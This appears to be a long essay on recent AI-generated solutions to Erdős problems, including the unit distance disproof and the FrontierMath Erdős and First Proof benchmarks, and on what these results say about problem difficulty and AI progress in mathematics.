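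Such a field has at most *C*<sup>*f*</sup> suitably scaled whole numbers whose coordinates all have size at most *R*, where *R* is fixed and *C* is a constant. Plotting the first coordinate of each gives a set of distinct points in the plane. The field may also have many numbers whose coordinates all have size exactly 1. Adding one of these to a point moves it by exactly 1 in the plane, often onto another point of the set. If there are enough of them, each point has on average at least *g*<sup>*f*</sup> others at distance 1, for a constant *g* greater than 1. With *n* = *C*<sup>*f*</sup> points, *g*<sup>*f*</sup> equals *n*<sup>δ</sup>, where δ = log *g*/log *C*. Since δ stays the same as *f* grows, the number of unit distances is of order *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> or more, which contradicts the conjecture.

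It remains to show that the fields have enough numbers of size 1. In each field, the chosen primes split into as many factors as possible. These factors come in pairs, and the number of ways to choose one from each pair grows exponentially with *f*. Not every combination produces a usable number, but enough do if a quantity called the root discriminant stays bounded as the fields grow. Golod and Shafarevich's 1964 work shows that infinite sequences of such fields exist. Number theorists knew this well, but its relevance to distances in the plane was a surprise.

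### What mathematicians added

The original proof gave no value for δ. Alon and colleagues published a shorter version with the announcement, using an observation by Will Sawin that a single prime is enough if it appears to a high power. Their example uses the prime 101 and gives a δ of about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. Sawin raised δ to 0.014114 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). For 10<sup>100</sup> points, *n*<sup>δ</sup> is about 26 with Sawin's value and almost exactly 1 with the earlier value.

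Someone asked about the best exponent on the website MathOverflow the day after the announcement, and people soon published computer-checkable certificates for particular values, according to the references in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026). The true exponent could still be anywhere from about 1.014 to 1.333. The methods also spread to other questions. Besides the disproof of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists later papers on finding the furthest pair in a set of points and on communication complexity.

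### Two problems about networks

The same announcement, on 1 August, included Astra's solutions to Problems 183 and 146.

Problem 183 concerns *N* points, with every pair joined by a line in one of *k* colours. The Ramsey number *R*<sub>*k*</sub>(3) is the smallest *N* for which three of the points must form a triangle of a single colour. It is 6 for two colours and 17 for three. Erdős offered $250 for finding the limit of its *k*-th root as *k* grows, and $100 for determining whether that limit is finite, according to *Multi-color Ramsey number for triangles*, a page in UC San Diego's collection.

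The earlier lower bounds were built from colourings that use few colours and have no one-coloured triangle. For example, the lines between five points can be coloured this way with two colours. Replacing each point with a copy of the whole arrangement in two new colours gives 25 points with four colours, and repeating this gives 5<sup>*k*/2</sup> points, or about 2.24<sup>*k*</sup>, with *k* colours. Better starting colourings had raised the base to about 3.28. The best upper bounds were a constant times *k*!, which grows much faster, so the limit could have been any number from about 3.28 up, or infinite.

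OpenAI's model proved that the limit of *R*<sub>*k*</sub>(3)<sup>1/*k*</sup> is infinite by showing that *R*<sub>*k*</sub>(3) is at least (*ck*<sup>1/3</sup>/log *k*)<sup>*k*</sup> for some constant *c*. *Multicolor Ramsey numbers of odd cycles are superexponential* (Steiner, 2026) describes the construction informally. The construction also builds large colourings from blocks, but it reuses colours for the lines between blocks instead of adding new ones. Each block has a set of colours that never appear inside it, and a line between two blocks gets a colour that is missing from exactly one of them. A one-coloured triangle therefore cannot have its corners in three different blocks, because no colour can be missing from exactly one block in every pair of the three.

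A triangle of one colour could still have two corners, *u* and *u*′, in one block and the third, *v*, in another. To prevent this, the construction gives every point a label for each colour, so that a line of that colour always joins points with different labels. It then chooses the colours of the lines between blocks so that if *uv* and *u*′*v* share a colour that is also used inside the block containing *u* and *u*′, those two points have the same label for that colour. The line *uu*′ therefore cannot have that colour. A lemma from research on hat-guessing puzzles, in which players guess the colour of their own hats from the hats they can see, shows that such a choice is always possible.

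Specialists are already working with the result. Steiner's paper is dated 4 August, three days after the announcement. It extends the result from triangles to longer odd cycles, with a proof that ChatGPT 5.6 found on its own. Rob Morris, a specialist in the subject, has written an exposition of OpenAI's bound, which *Decay-Ramsey Sequences* (Di Braccio and Griffiths, 2026) cites.

Problem 146 asks how many lines a network of *n* points can have without containing a given smaller network *H*. The points of *H* form two groups, with lines only between the groups, and every part of *H* has a point with at most *r* lines within that part. Erdős and Simonovits conjectured that the larger network can then have at most a constant times *n*<sup>2−1/*r*</sup> lines, which is a constant times *n*<sup>1.5</sup> for *r* = 2. Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov had proved a weaker bound, *n*<sup>1.875</sup>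 for *r* = 2, and the full conjecture when every point in one group has at most *r* lines. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture even for *r* = 2. According to Weisstein's *Erdős Degeneracy Conjecture*, it found a particular *H* for which the larger network can have at least a constant times *n*<sup>1.5+ε</sup> lines, for some fixed ε above zero.

### A neglected approach to a studied problem

Neglect of the whole problem cannot explain these results. But people can spend decades on a problem and hardly try the approach that works.

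Problem 1196, on primitive sets, may be an example. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) cites online commenters who say that people who had tried the problem began by restating it in terms of probability. GPT-5.4 Pro kept Erdős's original language, although Terence Tao says that its proof implicitly connects the numbers with probability. This difference in approach would explain why Jared Duker Lichtman missed a short proof despite thinking about the problem for seven years. However, the evidence is second-hand, and nobody has published a list of what people had tried before.

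The case is better documented for the unit distance problem. Erdős always believed his conjecture, and Bloom thinks people spent most of their effort trying to prove it. Tim Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, reports that the model spent a significant majority of it looking for a counterexample.

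Problem 183 has a similar history, although here the evidence is in the published bounds. Any one colouring with few colours gives a finite lower bound on the limit, such as 2.24 or 3.28. Better colourings could raise this bound indefinitely, but no single one could show that the limit is infinite. Proving that required a construction that becomes more efficient as the number of colours grows.

All three solutions are constructions, and two of them disprove conjectures of Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom mention another case from July, when Levent Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is that if a map defined by polynomials can be reversed near every point, then another polynomial map reverses it everywhere. We would expect this pattern if mathematicians had spent too little time trying to disprove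 conjectures they believed.

### Was the approach neglected because it was hard?

The work was less straightforward than a columnist for the Mathematical Association of America suggests by crediting the AI with assuming that Erdős was wrong and applying known approaches until one produced a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist who has since announced that he is joining OpenAI, had briefly looked for a counterexample himself. At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, he tried number fields but kept their degree bounded. He considered increasing the degree but found the idea "very scary" because such constructions are hard to reason about and often fail. Even someone who knows the general plan has to decide how large the primes should be, how many to use and how large a region to take points from.

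Sawin explains why the approach looked hopeless. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix a different number field and take more and more of its points, but this gives the same bound as the original grid, whichever field one chooses. A mathematician who tried a few fields would see no improvement and have no reason to try an infinite sequence of them. This may be why few people used the approach, in which case the neglect was a result of the difficulty.

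Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. Commonly useful hints would have short codes, so "look for a counterexample" might take only one bit. It should take more for someone confident that the conjecture is true. If that person gives a counterexample a 5% chance, the standard information measure is log<sub>2</sub> 20, or about 4.3 bits. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs a fairly short series of hints, much shorter than the series for Guth and Katz's proof about distinct distances.

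A calculation with invented numbers shows why the length matters. If the hints for a proof total 11 bits, there are 2,048 possible series of hints to explore. A mathematician who spent a week on each would need 39 years, but an AI system that spent ten minutes on each would need two weeks. With 30 bits, the same system would need about 20,000 years. The system could therefore find the first proof by trying every series, but it would need better judgment about where to look to find the second.

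Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who commented on the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one and they had spent about as long on it as they spent on the AI solution. She may be right, but the experts in her scenario would start with much of the answer, since they would be told to look for a counterexample and would already know the right number theory. OpenAI had asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the theory it used, and Wood had not heard of the problem before she saw the solution.

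A better test would use the next such proof before it is published. One group of specialists could be given only the problem, a second could also be told that the conjecture is false, and a third could be told which field of mathematics to use. If the second group often succeeded within a few weeks and the first did not, the main obstacle was deciding whether to prove or disprove the conjecture. If even the third group failed, the problem was hard even with the right approach. Researchers could run the same test on AI models whose training data predates the solution. OpenAI has measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing, but comparing results with and without hints would reveal more about why the problem stayed unsolved.

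Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence comes from people who tried the approach before May. Tsimerman is one of very few on record, and he tried it only briefly. His attempt suggests that the right direction was both neglected and difficult, which fits Bloom's account. Bloom thinks a person would have needed to work seriously on the problem, doubt the conjecture, persist with number fields and know enough of the relevant theory. Each condition is plausible, but few people would have met all four.

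### How Litt's view changed

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, commented on AI mathematics both before and after these results, and was often unimpressed. In a podcast that Epoch AI released when its collection of open problems was new, he compared the open problems that AI had solved to low- or mid-tier questions at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He said the models' ideas for his own deep problems were "almost always sort of nonsense". He had predicted that within a year AI would settle some "mildly interesting" conjectures, meaning ones that somebody had stated in print and, ideally, that someone had spent at least a few hours on. He thought this had arguably just happened.

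Castelvecchi's article appeared the day after OpenAI's announcement but did not mention the unit distance result. In it, Litt called the solution to Problem 1196 "reasonably interesting", unlike earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. He was still relatively unimpressed by AI's achievements but thought the sceptics were wrong about its potential. He was puzzled that the models were not already making big discoveries, given their extensive mathematical knowledge and strong reasoning ability.

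After checking the unit distance proof, he wrote that it was the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, rather than as a sign of what might come. He compared it to the solutions of a few well-known problems that had turned out to have short, clever proofs, such as Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Such cases had been rare, but he suspected that mathematicians were about to discover quite a few more. He suggested that these problems may have stayed open because people fixed on the wrong approach or the wrong belief about the answer, or because the solution needed ideas from an area they didn't know. If so, he added, specialisation has kept mathematicians from doing some good work.

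His change of mind is more informative than praise from someone who had expected success. It is also consistent with his earlier warning, in the podcast, that judging difficulty after seeing a proof is "a little dangerous" because it invites people to shift their standards. He claims only that the solution to the unit distance problem was short and clever, not that the problem was easy.

### Usefulness and forecasting

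The reason a conjecture stayed open matters little to someone who wants to know whether it is true. The unit distance proof led to new results within weeks, and they would be just as valuable if the main obstacle had been a mistaken belief. But the reason does affect how much mathematicians learn from the solution. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several of the experts OpenAI consulted said a proof of the conjecture would have been far richer mathematically than a counterexample. Bloom notes that the construction introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

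The explanation matters much more for predicting what AI systems will solve next. Suppose that ten of 100 famous open problems each have a short solution using an approach that specialists dismissed. If the systems' main advantage is patience and broad knowledge, they may solve those ten in quick succession and then slow down. If they are also getting better at finding long or unfamiliar arguments, there is no reason to expect them to stop at ten, though the first few successes would look much the same in both cases.

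Proofs that the accepted answer is right would be better evidence of the second kind of ability, especially if people had already worked hard on the same approach. OpenAI's August results include counterexamples, but also new upper bounds on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions, which must hold for every possible arrangement. These bounds count against the idea that AI can only find constructions people overlooked, although they do not show how much human effort had gone into the methods the model used.

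Gowers was relieved in May that the model had found a disproof, because he could imagine a system finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. But he bet that progress would not level off soon, and that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than expected. Litt's field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, may be a good place to test that prediction. He considers arguably all of its problems short of attention because it has so few specialists, but he thinks its well-known problems usually need new theory rather than a clever argument. In May he described AI's impact on the field as minimal, but did not expect it to stay that way for long.

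## A controlled test on problems chosen for difficulty

When OpenAI announced its solutions to problems 90, 146 and 183, it did not say how many other famous problems its models had failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom designed a benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, that counts failures as well. It was released on 1 September 2026 and consists of open problems that Bloom considered difficult and interesting. If he chose well, a solution to one of them can't be attributed to the problem's neglect.

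### How Bloom chose the problems

Bloom chose 65 of the 652 problems then open on his site, which became 68 conjectures. He chose only problems whose solution, whether a proof or a disproof, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it and would interest many people in the field. He set no limit on difficulty. Where Erdős's wording allowed several questions, he usually took the hardest, and he avoided pairs where solving one problem would immediately solve the other.

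The list includes the sunflower problem, the distinct distances problem and Problem 7, the covering question on which people have probably spent thousands of hours. It leaves out Problem 872, the game that hardly anyone has written about. But Bloom's criterion is how much mathematicians would value a solution, so it excludes neglected problems only indirectly. Adamczewski and Bloom say that most, but not all, of the chosen problems have received a lot of attention in recent decades.

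Epoch AI reports Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August. Those problems were excluded because the list had to contain only open problems. This puts older models at a slight disadvantage. Bloom could not choose a problem that someone had already solved with GPT-5.5, for example, so the low scores of older models are partly a result of how the problems were selected.

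### The rules

To solve a conjecture, a model must write a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation. Of the Lean statements, 50 come from DeepMind's library. Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. The model works offline, with mathematical software and a collection of papers up to 2022, and can delegate tasks to copies of itself. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

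The answer to the Hadwiger–Nelson problem is a number, which does not fit this format. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore entered the problem as three conjectures, one each for the answers 5, 6 and 7. Proving any one of them would settle the other two, so a single discovery could raise a model's score by more than four percentage points.

### Two solutions out of 68

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, problems 74 and 126. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

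Astra also disproved Problem 1 during this run, but the solution did not count. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers measured its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. At the correct prices, the disproof cost $405. The failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each, which was more than the intended budget.

The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the setup. The table covers all of Astra's attempts at the five conjectures it solved at least once.

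| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Another 56 conjectures remained unresolved after two to five completed attempts each, for a total of 172 attempts.

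If Astra took the same test again, it would probably score two again, because each of its other solutions cost more than $300. Its score on a different list of similar problems is less certain. Two successes in 68 are compatible with a true success rate from 0.4% to 10%, and a score of zero is compatible with a rate of up to 5%, so the totals alone do not show that Astra is better than any one of the other models. Its results on problems 74 and 126 are stronger evidence, because it solved both every time for less than $300, while the other four models failed on both.

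### The disproof of Problem 1

Problem 1 is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. Powers of two have this property, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 produce 16 different totals, from 0 to 15. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also produces 16 different totals, but its largest number is 7 instead of 8. The largest of the first *n* powers of two is half of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Erdős asked whether the largest number in any such set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

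Erdős dated the question to 1931, when he was 18, called it "perhaps my first serious problem", and offered $500 for an answer. In 1998 Tom Bohman found sets whose largest number is about 22% of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. In the other direction, Erdős and Leo Moser had shown that the largest number is at least a constant times 2<sup>*n*</sup>/√*n*. *New approaches to the Erdős Distinct Subset Sums Problem* (Hasratyan and Ruszinkó, 2026) lists four later papers that improved the constant. Since 1/√*n* shrinks towards zero, these results left the question open. Astra proved that the answer is no. However small a fraction one chooses, some set of this kind has a largest number below that fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

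One way to build such sets is to start with a few numbers whose totals stay different even when each number can be used several times. For example, using 11, 14 and 15 up to three times each gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different totals. Adding the double of each number gives the set {11, 14, 15, 22, 28, 30}. Choosing from 11 and 22 gives 0, 11, 22 or 33, the same totals as using 11 up to three times, and the same holds for the other two pairs. The 64 selections from the six numbers therefore have 64 different totals. The largest number in the set is 30, while the largest of the first six powers of two is 32.

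The same trick works with *d* starting numbers, each used up to *Q* − 1 times, where *Q* is a power of two. If the largest starting number is *b*, repeated doubling gives a set whose largest number is *b*/*Q*<sup>*d*−1</sup> times the largest in a set of equally many powers of two. In the example this ratio is 15/16. Disproving Erdős's conjecture requires making the ratio arbitrarily small.

No fixed number of starting numbers can do this. There are *Q*<sup>*d*</sup> combinations, and each has a total of at most (*Q* − 1)*db*. The totals can all be different only if the ratio is greater than 1/*d*, so the collection of starting numbers has to keep growing.

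*A negative answer to the Erdős-Sárkőzy question* (Costa, 2026) describes OpenAI's construction as supplying numbers whose combinations stay different over large ranges. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Astra's proof uses larger and larger matrices (square grids of numbers) whose determinants approach zero. The proof does not establish how large a set must be to get below a given fraction, though they think a little more work could probably fix that.

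Costa used the construction to settle a similar question by Erdős and Sárközy, with powers of three instead of powers of two. Specialists had been improving the bounds in Problem 1 for decades, and the idea was useful elsewhere within weeks, so this was not a neglected problem with a routine answer.

### The other four solutions

Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962. A tree is a connected network without closed loops. The conjecture is that a network of *n* points with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines contains every tree with *k* points. An easy proof shows that twice as many lines are enough. Mathematicians had proved the full conjecture in many special cases, and Chung's collection calls it "one of the most tantalizing problems in extremal graph theory".

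Astra's proof arranges the *n* points in every possible order and counts the lines that end at the first point. If the network has *m* lines, the average count is 2*m*/*n*. A star is a tree with one central point joined to the *k* − 1 others. If the network contains no such star, no point has more than *k* − 2 lines, so the average is at most *k* − 2. The proof shows by induction, using the order of the points, that the same limit holds for any missing tree with *k* points. So *m* is at most (*k* − 2)*n*/2, as the conjecture requires. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant".

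In Problem 126, one takes *n* whole numbers, adds each pair, and counts the primes that divide at least one of the sums. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that the count is at least a constant times log *n*. Erdős later asked several times for a proof that it grows faster than log *n*. Astra showed that it is at least a constant times √*n*.

A network is bipartite if its points split into two groups with lines only between the groups. Problem 74 concerns infinite networks that are almost bipartite, in the sense that any *n* of their points can be made bipartite by removing at most *f*(*n*) lines, where *f* grows without limit but very slowly. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours if joined points must have different colours. Astra proved that three colours are always enough if *f* grows slowly enough. Its proof removes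 lines in stages until the network is bipartite and needs only two colours, then puts them back, using the third colour in a few carefully controlled places.

Problem 571 is to determine which growth rates are possible for the largest number of lines in a network of *n* points that doesn't contain a given bipartite network. Astra proved that every rate *n*<sup>α</sup> occurs when α is a fraction that is at least 1 and less than 2. Bloom thinks this is the hardest of the five proofs, and that specialists will need some time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

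### Did the list still contain easy problems?

Some of the chosen problems may have had simple solutions that people overlooked, and Problem 126 is the most likely example. Astra's four proofs of it use three different arguments, all elementary and reasonably short. If a problem has several short proofs, a specialist who looked for one would have had a fair chance of finding it. The summary of the problem also lists no progress between 1934 and Astra's proof. Problem 548 has a short proof too, but the many special cases proved earlier show that people had worked hard on it and missed that proof.

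The test's format may also explain why so many of the solutions are elementary. A proof that relies on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library costs far more to write, and a model could hardly have produced the Lean version of the unit distance disproof for $300. The test therefore favours problems with an overlooked elementary solution, although Bloom chose the list to avoid easy problems. The scores may substantially underestimate what the models can prove in ordinary prose.

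The choice also reflects one person's taste. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, a favourite subject of both Erdős and Bloom. Adamczewski and Bloom would be surprised if one new idea solved all seven, but if it did, a model's score would rise by ten percentage points. Nobody else has drawn up a list by the same criterion, so we can't tell how much the results would change if someone else chose the problems.

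### Two scores of about 3%

DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems, or 2.5%, and Astra solved 2 of the 68 chosen conjectures, or 2.9%. The similar rates don't mean that the two systems are about equally good, because Bloom chose the 68 conjectures for their difficulty and interest, while the 353 statements were not selected for either.

The hypothetical weak and strong systems from earlier show how much this can matter. The weak system solves 30% of easy problems and 0.05% of hard ones, and the strong system solves 60% and 5%. Suppose 29 of the 353 statements were easy and all 68 chosen conjectures were hard.

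| | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected solutions on the list of 353 | 9 (2.5%) | 34 (9.5%) |
| Expected solutions on the list of 68 | 0.03 (0.05%) | 3.4 (5%) |

A score of about 3% on the longer list would then suggest a weak system, while the same score on the shorter list would suggest a strong one. The weak system would have less than a 0.1% chance of solving two or more of the 68. But if six of Bloom's problems were easy, that chance would rise to 59%. So the result is strong evidence of ability only if nearly all the chosen problems are hard.

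### What happened to the list by the end of October

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI. Many of the solutions came from the large collection of results that OpenAI released that month. So at least 12 of the 63 conjectures that Astra had not solved in any attempt were solved within about two months. As in the earlier sweeps, one system's failure to solve a problem was weak evidence that the problem was out of reach.

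The figure of 17 is not a success rate for any model, because we do not know how many of the 68 problems OpenAI's model tried. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out that OpenAI has not released data on which of its roughly 4,000 problems its model failed to solve. The checking was also less uniform. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results in the release came with a complete Lean proof. When it was written, on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

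Published solutions will eventually enter the training data of new models. Adamczewski and Bloom propose leaving out the problems solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. This prevents a model from scoring by recalling published solutions, but it also removes the successes of earlier models. If they left out all 17 solved problems, Astra would score zero on the remaining 51, and a later model that solved one of them would look better even if it could not have solved problems 74 and 126.

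### Problems with a private solution

The First Proof project deals with unknown difficulty in another way, by using problems that their contributors have solved but not published. Few other people may have tried these problems, but that does not matter much here because the contributors can say how long each one took to solve.

For the second batch, the organisers asked for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. Contributors estimated each problem's difficulty, for example by how long it had taken them to solve, and tried their problems on several models for up to 30 minutes. According to *First Proof Second Batch*, the organisers dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another at its author's request after a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. This screening catches overlooked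 answers, which are common among Erdős problems. Nature called this round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

On seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems received a passing grade. Referees thought at least one attempt at each of two others might be repairable with substantial work. No system made much progress on the remaining problem, Larry Guth's in metric geometry. Three systems solved a problem posed by Richard Schwartz, all by adapting a proof he had already published for a similar problem. A problem whose solution is unpublished therefore may not need a new idea.

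Since someone has solved every First Proof problem, a failure cannot mean that no solution exists. Referees read the answers in ordinary prose, so a proof that uses deep theorems is not at a disadvantage. However, the organisers have to exclude unsolved problems and cap the length of the known proof. They also need new problems and about 30 expert referees for each round, whereas FrontierMath Erdős can test another model on the same problems without referees.

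The cap on difficulty already limits the test. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) allowed proofs of up to 12 pages, and First Proof (2026) reports that at least one of the five systems solved each of the ten problems. OpenAI's latest model solved seven problems in the third batch, up from five in the second. But the problems were new, and if the model had not improved, chance would still produce a gain at least that large about a third of the time. Scores on so few problems also depend on whether unanswered ones count. Anthropic's Siege solved three problems, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that it submitted nothing for five of the ten. It therefore solved 30% of the problems but 60% of those it answered.

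GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of the First Proof problems for a total of $36, and 3% of Bloom's conjectures with a budget of at least $300 per conjecture. Part of the gap comes from the requirement to write proofs in Lean. Much of the rest is probably because a person had already solved each First Proof problem in 12 pages, while nobody had solved Bloom's conjectures.

### The missing comparison

Adamczewski and Bloom did not run the same models on the 587 open problems that Bloom left out. Jenne and colleagues sampled conjectures at random, which kept personal taste out of the selection, but they used different problems and a different method of checking. So nobody knows how much Bloom's selection lowered the scores.

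Trying each of the 587 problems once would cost at most about $176,000, at $300 per attempt. That is less than the researchers spent on all their attempts at the chosen 68, although many of the 587 would first need a Lean statement. If Astra solved 60 of them, or about 10%, a rate as low as the one on Bloom's list would occur by chance less than one time in 20. His selection would then have removed many easier problems, as he intended. If Astra solved only 3%, the problems he left out would be about as hard for it as the ones he chose. This is possible because people and AI systems had already solved many of the easiest Erdős problems before August.
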